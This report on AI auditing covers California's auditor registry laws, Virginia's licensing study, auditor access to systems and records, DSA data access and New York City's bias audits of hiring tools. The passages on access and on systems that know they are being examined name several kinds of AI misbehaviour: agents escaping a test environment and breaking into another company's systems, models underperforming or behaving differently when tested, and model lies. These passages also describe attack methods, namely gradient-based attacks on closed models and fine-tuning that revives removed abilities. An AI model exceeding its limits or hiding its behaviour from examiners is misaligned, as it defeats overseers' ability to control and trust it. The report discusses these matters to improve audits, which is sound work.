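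If the large accounting firms dominate the writing of the framework, it could favour skills in documentation and controls over the ability to test a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has called for a profession that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". The NTIA saw the same danger in auditor certification in general. Certification can raise quality, but it can also restrict the supply of evaluators if the requirements are too strict or too few bodies control them.

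### California's two laws

California has gone further than Britain by writing rules for auditors into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 creates an optional state designation for auditors with demonstrated expertise.

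| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state creates | A public registry of AI auditors | A designation as an "independent verification organization" |
| Deadline | Registry by 1 January 2029 | Criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 |
| Does an auditor need it? | Yes, to offer, sell or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 | No |
| Does the law oblige companies to hire an auditor? | No | No |
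| How the law deals with competence | The auditor must assign a team that has the necessary skills | The state must consider technical expertise when it writes the criteria |

AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems implemented for an AI system and necessary for compliance with state law. An earlier version covered only audits that a state statute required. The final wording can also apply to an audit that a company commissions voluntarily to check its compliance. It is less clear whether the definition applies when an auditor only calculates the hiring tool's impact ratio and doesn't examine the vendor's controls.

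To register, an auditor must list the California laws under which it audits and any certifications it holds, according to the enacted text in CalMatters. It must also submit a description of its services in at most 500 words and a standard operating procedure. In the procedure, the auditor must name the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable, but it may redact trade secrets. The state will publish this information with the auditor's registration number.

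The law requires the auditor to staff each audit with people who "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" for it. It does not require an exam, a minimum period of experience or a trial audit. Applying the requirement to the whole team is right, because auditing the hiring tool takes six skills and no single expert needs to have them all. But the auditor initially decides whether its own team qualifies, and the state may not discover an unqualified team until someone complains.

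Other duties make complaints easier to investigate. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, and each report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do. The state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to contest the removal or correct the problem.

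Licensed accountants must register too, but they can satisfy the rules on competence and independence by following their own profession's standards. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This avoids duplicate rules, but the same audit may fall under different standards depending on who does it. According to an August 2025 Senate fiscal analysis, the board had warned that an earlier version of the bill would probably lead to inconsistencies in who performs audits and how.

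Registration could be expensive for auditors. The same analysis put the cost of the earlier scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year, and the law lets the state charge fees up to its reasonable costs. If fees had to cover $5 million, they would average $50,000 a year each for 100 auditors or $10,000 each for 500. A large accounting firm could easily pay either amount, but a university group that does two audits a year would struggle to. The state may therefore have to set fees well below cost to avoid reducing the supply of auditors.

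SB 813 concerns the designation of more expert auditors. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy. The state must develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Designated organisations must report to the state and the legislature every year on their methods and funding.

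Under the law, no company has to hire one of these organisations or undergo a covered audit to develop or use AI in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office also calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But companies may feel some pressure to be audited, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

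Demand for audits may arrive before either scheme is working. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". California's criteria are due in 2028, and its ban on unregistered auditors starts in 2029. The state could legally open the registry on the day the ban begins, which would leave auditors no time to register beforehand.

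### Virginia's study of licensing

Virginia considered licensing organisations to verify AI systems but chose to study the question first. As introduced in January 2026, HB 797 would have let organisations apply to the state's IT agency for a licence, with an advisory board to help the agency license and audit them, according to VPAP's *Virginia Information Technologies Agency; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026).

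In the enacted version, published in *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly asks a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for such organisations is feasible. The commission must consider how large the risks are, whether they can be measured, which standards exist and what a framework would cost. It has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. The legislature gave the commission $25,000 for the work, and the report was due on 1 November 2026.

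Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates the act by describing it as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation. The group, which supports such laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. Virginia's question about measurement is the right one to ask before licensing anybody, because an examiner can't tell whether an applicant measures a risk well if nobody knows how to measure it.

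### The dispute over a registry without standards

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed AB 1405 as premature. A Senate analysis from July 2025 quotes their argument that the bill "almost lacks any identifiable standards" and would create a false sense of security. Companies would pay for audits of uneven quality, and the public would trust the audits because the auditors were on a state list. The coalition called the existing supply of AI audits "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to be certified professionals who answer to clear standards and face consequences for negligence.

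Supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The campaign group TechEquity Action argued that a new field needs structure to grow, and that the bill would help create a body of qualified auditors. Oakland Privacy, another campaign group, told the Senate's judiciary committee that a registry would help companies that had never bought an audit to find a suitable auditor. In their July 2026 analysis of SB 813, staff of an Assembly committee took the coalition's letter as evidence that California had no framework for deciding who may audit and against which standards, which in their view was why audit bills kept failing.

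SB 813 was meant to supply part of that framework. An earlier version would have set up a seven-member commission to publish standards for AI systems. The Chamber also opposed that version unless it was amended, arguing that seven people could not have enough expertise for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It pointed to established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts. Legislators removed the commission and the state-written standards in August 2026.

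The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents large software companies, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill, objecting that applicants for designation need no minimum experience, record of comparable audits, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The objection is fair, because although the state could add such conditions when it writes the criteria, the law obliges it only to consider expertise. The industry consistently prefers international standards to Californian ones, but those standards do not yet settle how to test most systems, so waiting for them would leave buyers with even less guidance.

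The objection to AB 1405 is strong as a warning about what registration proves. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised standards only where appropriate ones are available, and for many systems none are. The state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must display their registration numbers in their advertising, but the advertising need not include that disclaimer, so an employer could easily mistake the number for a licence.

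The objection is weaker as a reason to have no registry. Without one, the same auditors could sell the same audits, and buyers would know less about their methods and past misconduct. The NTIA suggested that transparency about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, and AB 1405 requires some of that transparency. Rules can also protect careful auditors. An auditor of technology companies argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market keeps those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The auditor would benefit from such rules, but the underpriced audits in Gujarat show that undercutting does happen.

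California's registry doesn't exist yet, so nobody can say whether it will inform buyers more than it misleads them. The state could improve it by adopting further professional standards, including on competence, as the law allows. It could require applicants to find planted faults in a test dataset, or have a second team repeat a random sample of registered auditors' work and publish how often the results agreed. Employers could then compare firms by how well they audit.

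## Getting access to the system and its records

Even a skilled team can judge only what it gets to see. If the auditors of the hiring tool can only submit invented applications and read the rankings, they can test whether a man's name moves a CV up the list, but not how many women reached the first page last spring, because that figure has to come from the vendor's logs. The employer should therefore list what the auditors need for each of its criteria before signing the contract.

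### What each kind of access can settle

| Access | Questions it can settle | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use, like any other applicant | Whether a blind applicant can complete the form | How the tool ranks people |
| A test interface that returns scores for the auditor's own inputs | Whether changing one detail, such as a name, changes the score | How real applicants fared, and whether the live tool runs the same version |
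| Logs and outcome data | Impact ratios for real applicants, and which version ranked them | Why the scores differ, and what happened to anyone missing from the logs |
| Training data and design documents | Whether the past decisions in the data favoured men, and which tests the developers ran | Whether the finished tool behaves as the documents describe |
| Model internals | What information the model uses, and whether it has weaknesses that ordinary tests miss | How recruiters use the ranking |
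| Staff interviews | Who makes decisions, and where the auditor should look next | Error rates, and anything the staff don't know or won't admit |

Public use and a test interface are both black-box access, while white-box access includes the model's internals. The meaning of "grey-box" varies more. Some researchers use it for a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that these probabilities let an evaluator estimate directly how a model tends to behave, without sampling many answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses the term for access to logs, the standing instructions given to a model and records of the actions an agent took, but not to any internals. A contract should therefore list the items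 the auditor will receive. The employer may already hold some of them, since companies that use another firm's model often keep their own logs.

### Why black-box access may be too little

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs miss too much, mainly because they can try only a tiny share of the texts that people might send to it. Testing can therefore prove that a fault exists but not that there are none.

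An auditor with access to a model's internals can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. The model's gradients show how small changes to an input would change the output, and an algorithm can use them to find such inputs. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by using this method on an open model and then trying the results on the closed one.

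Black-box access also hides which component produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if somebody steals the model and runs it without the filter. White-box auditors can train the model further on a few examples, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to remove.

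Tests run from outside the system can also mislead. The results depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try, and a developer that knows the tests can fix those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its decision can't replace examining its internals, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data and documents too, which they call "outside-the-box" access. For example, researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the datasets directly. They would have been less likely to find it by questioning a model trained on them.

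The argument is strongest for criteria that prohibit an event outright, such as an agent disclosing one applicant's data to another. It is weaker for averages such as an impact ratio, which depends only on who reached the first page, because the auditor can calculate it without knowing how the model works.

### What outsiders can do with less

Outsiders with little access have exposed serious failures. ProPublica worked from defendants' records, and the researchers who audited commercial facial analysis saw only the systems' outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the specific system in use. Users and outside researchers also notice behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). But they usually cannot explain what they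 find. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out that most audits of recommendation systems infer the algorithm's behaviour from outputs, which reveals its effects but little about its mechanism.

In simulated audits, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that how much access an auditor needs depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, how many queries it could use and how much of the audited model it could see.

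In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Allowing the larger auditors up to 100 queries instead of 4 reduced their average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The second task was to detect a dishonest developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor did no better than chance (AUC of 0.50) when it saw only the outputs, however many queries it used. The average AUC rose to about 0.7 when the auditor had access to the raw score and all the internal layers.

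In the third task, the auditor had to recognise lies told by four large language models. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers achieved an AUC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 achieved with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Even with full access and the most data, the AUC averaged 0.67 for types of lie not used in training, compared with 0.99 for the type that was.

The first two tasks used small artificial classifiers with five input features, so the exact figures won't apply to a commercial tool, but the pattern is still useful. An auditor who needs an impact ratio should ask for more records before asking for the model's weights. If the auditor suspects that the test interface returns false scores, other evidence is needed.

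### Confidentiality, secure rooms and redaction

Auditors who get deeper access can lose the freedom to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts can let developers influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

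The terms of an outside investigation can be narrow. In a recent case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Journalists who test a product from outside see far less, but they can publish everything they find.

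Trade secrets are still a legitimate concern, but companies can protect them without hiding the audit's result. Auditors can examine the model in a secure room on the company's premises, from which they cannot take a copy. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Auditors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their tests on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or write tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. Remote tests are cheaper than site visits, but the auditor has to establish that the company ran them on the right model.

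Companies often object that auditors might leak what they see. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version of the report and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator. The contract should limit redaction to defined secrets. If it let the vendor redact all non-public information, the vendor could remove almost any finding, since a new finding is non-public by definition. In the report on the hiring tool, the vendor could reasonably remove the formula that weighs experience against education, but it should not be able to remove the impact ratio, the tool's version number, the number of missing records or the list of requests it refused. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, someone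 who works for neither should decide.

Some laws now set terms of access too, as Illinois does for audits of frontier developers.

### How Facebook left out half its American users

Broad access is of little use if the data is incomplete. Through Social Science One, a research consortium, Facebook gave academics a dataset with about 10 trillion cells. It contained the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions for every web link that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017, broken down by characteristics such as country, age and political identity.

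In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the US data it had given researchers left out everyone without detectable political leanings, about half of its users in the country. Researchers had been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) reports that the company apologised by email and on a call with 47 people.

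Fabio Giglietto, an Italian social media researcher, found the error by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published, according to The Independent. The dataset gave totals for each link but did not list users, so researchers could not count the people in it and needed an outside figure for comparison.

Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to a finished paper, warning that it described only the half of American users who had interacted with Facebook in certain ways. A larger sample of the same kind would not have helped, because the missing users differed from those included.

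The mistake made Facebook look worse. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data, the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The corrected figure was still almost three times the 2.5% in a representative sample, because the dataset left out links with fewer than 100 public shares, an exclusion Facebook had disclosed from the start. An auditor therefore has to look for undisclosed gaps and also work out how the disclosed ones affect the result.

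### Checking where the evidence comes from

The safest way to sample the hiring tool's records is for the auditor to write the database query, watch it run on the live system and take the output directly. If the vendor prepares a spreadsheet later instead, it has more opportunity to drop records, deliberately or by accident.

The auditor then reconciles the totals with a source outside the vendor's control. Suppose the employer's own list shows that 500 men and 200 women applied for warehouse jobs, but the logs contain only 660 people. If the 40 missing applicants are all women who did not reach the first page, the logs show 20 of 160 women on that page, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 20 of 200, or 10%. The impact ratio then appears to be 0.63 instead of 0.5.

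Records can differ even when their totals match. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a check of web pages in which 298 pages had changed between two visits, but 294 of them were the same length. The auditor should therefore trace individuals in both directions as well as comparing totals. Looking up 50 people from the employer's list in the logs tests whether records are missing from the logs, and looking up 50 people from the logs in the employer's list tests whether any were invented.

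A version identifier lets the auditor check that the evidence comes from the deployed tool. The auditor can compute a digital fingerprint of the model file and settings on the live server and compare it with the fingerprint of the version under test. If they differ, the test results may not apply to the tool recruiters use.

Signing a log makes later changes detectable, but the log can still be incomplete. In the same web-page check, 74 recordings stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A signature on any of them would have been valid even though part of the page was missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme therefore requires a record's description of what it covers to include whether the observation finished.

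An auditor can use a surprise test to check the whole process, from application to log. With the employer's permission, the auditor submits a few invented applications through the ordinary website without telling the vendor. If, a month later, the applications are missing from the logs or their logged scores differ from the originals, the vendor should explain why.

An auditor who can run the model does not have to repeat everything. In a scheme from *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the parties publicly select a sample, the company runs the model on it once, and later auditors re-run only a fraction of the cases. The saving comes from simple probability. If the company has misreported a share *g* of its yes-or-no results, the chance that *k* random checks catch at least one false result is:

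1 − (1 − *g*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 1% of the company's results are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false result. Estimating the same statistic from scratch to within one percentage point would take around 10,000 cases. The company must commit to its answer for every case before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could correct only those.

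### When the system knows it is being examined

An auditee that expects an inspection can tidy its files, brief its staff or send test queries to a better version of the product. A model can also behave differently, without anyone intending it, if it detects the unusual wording or artificial setting of a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says black-box audit results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the system responds to the auditor as it would to any other user.

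Good behaviour in an announced test is therefore weaker evidence than the same behaviour in live records or a surprise test. If the hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.9 in the test interface and 0.7 in the logs, the auditor should report both figures and base the conclusion about fairness on the logs. Announcing a test usually weakens evidence of bad behaviour less, since a company that games a test is trying to pass it. In tests of dangerous abilities, however, a low score is the weaker evidence, because a model that underperforms during the test will appear less capable than it is. If the auditor cannot rule out such effects, they should limit their opinion to how the system behaved under test conditions.

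### Access without the company's consent

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to large platforms' data, separately from the yearly audits that platforms must commission under Article 37. Researchers apply to the platform for data that is already public and to a national regulator for non-public data, which the regulator can then require the platform to provide. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says the non-public data available this way can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents.

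To get data as vetted researchers, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and publish their results free of charge. The duty to provide access covers only the very largest services. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of these services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A vendor of hiring software is unlikely ever to be added.

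The route to non-public data opened in late October 2025 and has produced little so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September regulators still had not approved any applications, according to a conference talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

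Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the failed applications in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Almost four months later, they learned that their application had failed on five of seven points. They worked full-time at universities but had not proved that they were vetted researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator decides on applications for TikTok data because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland.

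The two researchers accept much of the blame. They had applied before the regulators published their guidance. They now advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Strict vetting is defensible for data this sensitive, but an auditor with eight weeks to finish cannot rely on a procedure that took almost four months to reject an application. A platform can also still seek amendments after the regulator has made its request, according to Mondaq.

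The Commission has enforced access to public data more strongly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7% of applications in May 2024 and had three part-time employees assessing them. The Commission also decided that X may not use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from scraping (collecting publicly visible data with a program). Researchers do not have to ask X first, but X may block them until they show that they qualify.

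Elsewhere, outsiders can face legal threats for the same work. X has sued researchers, and Facebook threatened the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2021. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect good-faith research and auditing from liability as long as the auditor follows established good practice. For someone testing the hiring tool from outside, good practice might mean submitting no more fictitious applications than the test needs, leaving real applicants' data alone and telling the vendor about a security hole before publishing it. A safe harbour would not oblige the vendor to hand over its logs.

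## Measuring bias in hiring tools: New York City's required audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Local Law 144 specifies which measure auditors must calculate from a hiring tool's logs, which groups they must compare and the timetable for audits. It doesn't set a passing result, and it largely leaves employers to judge whether it applies to them.

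### Which tools the law covers and what employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. It covers such software only when the output is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An output meets the definition if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

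Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties. The law covers an employer that interviews the top 50 applicants in the tool's ranking, but not one that gives the ranking 30% of the weight and a written test 40%, unless the ranking can overrule the other factors. In its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP also excludes tools that search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because the people they find or invite have not yet applied for a specific job.

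An employer that uses a covered tool for a job based at a New York office has three main duties:

- It must have an independent auditor's bias audit that is no more than a year old.
- It must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and impact ratios, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it started using the tool.
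- It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. A vendor can commission the audit and share it with its customers, though the employer remains responsible. The law bars auditors with certain ties to the employer or vendor, but the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

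The fines are small for a large company. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets them at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of daily use at the top rate would cost $547,500. Missing notices are separate violations and could add to that total. DCWP checks only whether employers have the audit and give the notices. It refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and applicants can still sue.

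### Two formulas and no pass mark

The calculation depends on what the tool does. If it selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor uses selection rates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median:

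impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The auditor compares the sexes, then racial and ethnic groups, then combinations such as Asian women. In DCWP's example this produces 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios.

The second formula can miss disparities in who gets selected. Suppose the tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, 80 men and 20 women, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of audits published under the law, calls the median unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds. It recommends that auditors also report disparities at other points in the range of scores.

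Local Law 144 sets no passing score for either formula. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 on time has complied with the law and can keep using the tool under it. DCWP says the law requires no specific action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Most readers compare the published ratios with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline under which enforcement agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio alone can't settle whether a tool discriminates unlawfully.

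The law relies on publishing audit results rather than setting a limit on bias. *Null Compliance* explains that job seekers were meant to use the audits to make informed choices, which would lead employers and vendors to use fairer models. This works only if job seekers can find and understand the audits and have other jobs to apply for.

### How certain a ratio is

Suppose the hiring tool selects 120 of 400 men and 60 of 250 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.79 and would not meet the rule.

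A result that depends on one person needs a margin of error. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

√(1/60 − 1/250 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.136

For a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies and divides the ratio by *e*<sup>1.96 × 0.136</sup> ≈ 1.31, which gives a range of about 0.61 to 1.04. These figures are therefore compatible both with a tool that selects women almost 40% less often than men and with one that selects both at the same rate.

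If the logs are complete, the ratio for these 650 people is exactly 0.80. The interval reflects uncertainty about how the tool would treat other applicants like them, which an employer wants to know when deciding whether to keep the tool. At the same selection rates, the auditor would need records for roughly 570 men and 360 women before the interval excluded equal treatment.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) doesn't require a confidence interval. Its rules use the phrase "statistically significant bias audit" as the test of whether an employer has enough data, but the department has set no specific requirement for significance and leaves the judgement to the auditor.

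### Why small groups defeat the measure

The problem is much worse for small groups. Suppose the tool selects 5 of 20 applicants from one ethnic group and again selects 120 of 400 from the most selected group. The table shows this result and how it would change if the tool selected one more or one fewer person from the small group.

| Selected out of 20 | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
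|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.67 | 0.27–1.62 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.83 | 0.38–1.81 |
| 6 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.50–1.99 |

Selecting one more applicant moves the group from a clear failure to a pass, and selecting a second brings its rate level with the larger group's. Suppose the larger group's rate is fixed at 30%. If the tool gave everyone a 30% chance, a group of 20 would still fall below an impact ratio of 0.8 in about 24% of audits. If the tool gave the smaller group only half that chance, the group would still reach 0.8 or more in about 17% of audits. With intervals this wide, an auditor should not conclude either that the tool disadvantages the group or that it doesn't.

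Under DCWP's rules, auditors may leave out the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. But a group's share is a poor guide to whether it is large enough for a useful estimate. One of the department's examples has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the total, so the auditor must report their ratio. Three of them scored above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, it would have been 0.67. In a pool of 50,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 900, even though that is enough people for a useful estimate.

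The exclusions affect some groups much more than others. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits frequently gave no ratio for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders or for American Indians and Alaska Natives. An auditor could instead publish every ratio with its interval and combine several years of records if the tool hasn't changed. Readers would then see when the evidence about a group is weak, which is more useful to them than a missing ratio.

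### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Auditors can calculate ratios only for applicants whose sex or race is on record. DCWP doesn't let them use software to infer missing details. This keeps wrong guesses out of the results, but the published ratios may then describe only a minority of applicants. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 83% reported missing information on race, sex or both. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

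To show how much this could matter, the researchers calculated a range for each group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* other applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's selection rate could lie anywhere between:

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The lower figure applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The higher figure applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. If the example with 60 of 250 women selected also included 100 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be as low as 60/350 = 17% or as high as 160/350 = 46%. With the men's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.52.

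By this method, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios for which the researchers could calculate a range. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The lower figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

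Auditors could easily narrow the range, because the logs show whether the tool selected each unknown applicant. If it selected 30 of the 100, the women's rate is lowest when only the 70 rejected applicants are women and highest when only the 30 selected applicants are. The women's rate then lies between 60/320 and 90/280, and the impact ratio between 0.63 and 1.07 instead of 0.57 and 1.52. These figures are still illustrations, since the men's rate would also change if some of the unknown applicants were men. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report results for people of unknown sex or race, which the law doesn't require.

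### Other employers' applicants and invented ones

An employer may rely on an audit that combines records from several users of the same tool if the employer has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. DCWP sets no minimum contribution, and the companies don't have to hire for the same kind of job.

Pooling helps with small groups, but it can hide how one employer uses the tool. Suppose an employer selects 30 of its 100 male applicants and 12 of its 100 female applicants, perhaps because it sets a higher threshold for the jobs that women apply for. The other employers in the pool select 3,000 of 10,000 men and 3,000 of 10,000 women. The first employer's own ratio is 0.40, but it may publish the ratio for the whole pool, which is 0.99.

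Gerchick and colleagues found signs of pooling in several reports. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted audits of tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, and the results seemed likely to come from the same analyses. This may be lawful, but readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit described the employer that posted it.

Employers may also limit the data to a region or a period, as long as the audit discloses its source and explains the limit. An employer with four quarters of noisy results could pick the best quarter and describe it accurately. Fixing the period before anyone calculates a ratio would prevent this.

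If there are too few records of the tool in use, the auditor may use test data, which means any other data. DCWP requires only an explanation of the test data's source and why the auditor needed it. About 16% of the reports in the study used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores are the same on average for every group, whatever the real tool does, so the resulting ratios contain no information about the tool. Running realistic applications through the tool would produce better test data.

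### What an impact ratio cannot show

An impact ratio doesn't measure validity, which is whether the people a tool ranks highly do the job better. A tool that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large pool, but it wouldn't help the employer find better workers. A low ratio also doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, because the groups may differ in something the job really requires. One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit consisting only of impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias.

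The ratio is still worth calculating, although the objection is correct about what it means. An auditor can use a low ratio to decide where to check whether the tool's criteria are necessary for the job. One way to check is to compare applicants' scores with their later performance at work. But the employer has performance data only for the people it hired, so a tool that wrongly rejects good applicants can still look accurate.

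The required ratios also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. They omit disability, age and pregnancy, and nearly every audit in the study left them out too. Adding a single ratio for disability would help less than it seems. A timed test might shut out applicants with dyslexia but have no effect on wheelchair users, and a ratio that combined the two groups would understate the harm to applicants with dyslexia. An auditor would probably learn more by watching people with different disabilities use the tool.

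Each audit covers one tool, but applicants may pass through several. If a CV screen, an online test and a video interview each have an impact ratio of 0.9 for the same group, all three meet the four-fifths rule. Over the whole process, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for published audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city has no public collection of audits, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours on employers' and auditors' websites and search engines. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered tools from 22 vendors.

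Only 11 firms produced the audit reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of them, and BABL AI, whose founder argues for reusing existing assurance frameworks, produced 16%. Because these three firms produced more than half of the reports, how they interpret the rules matters a great deal.

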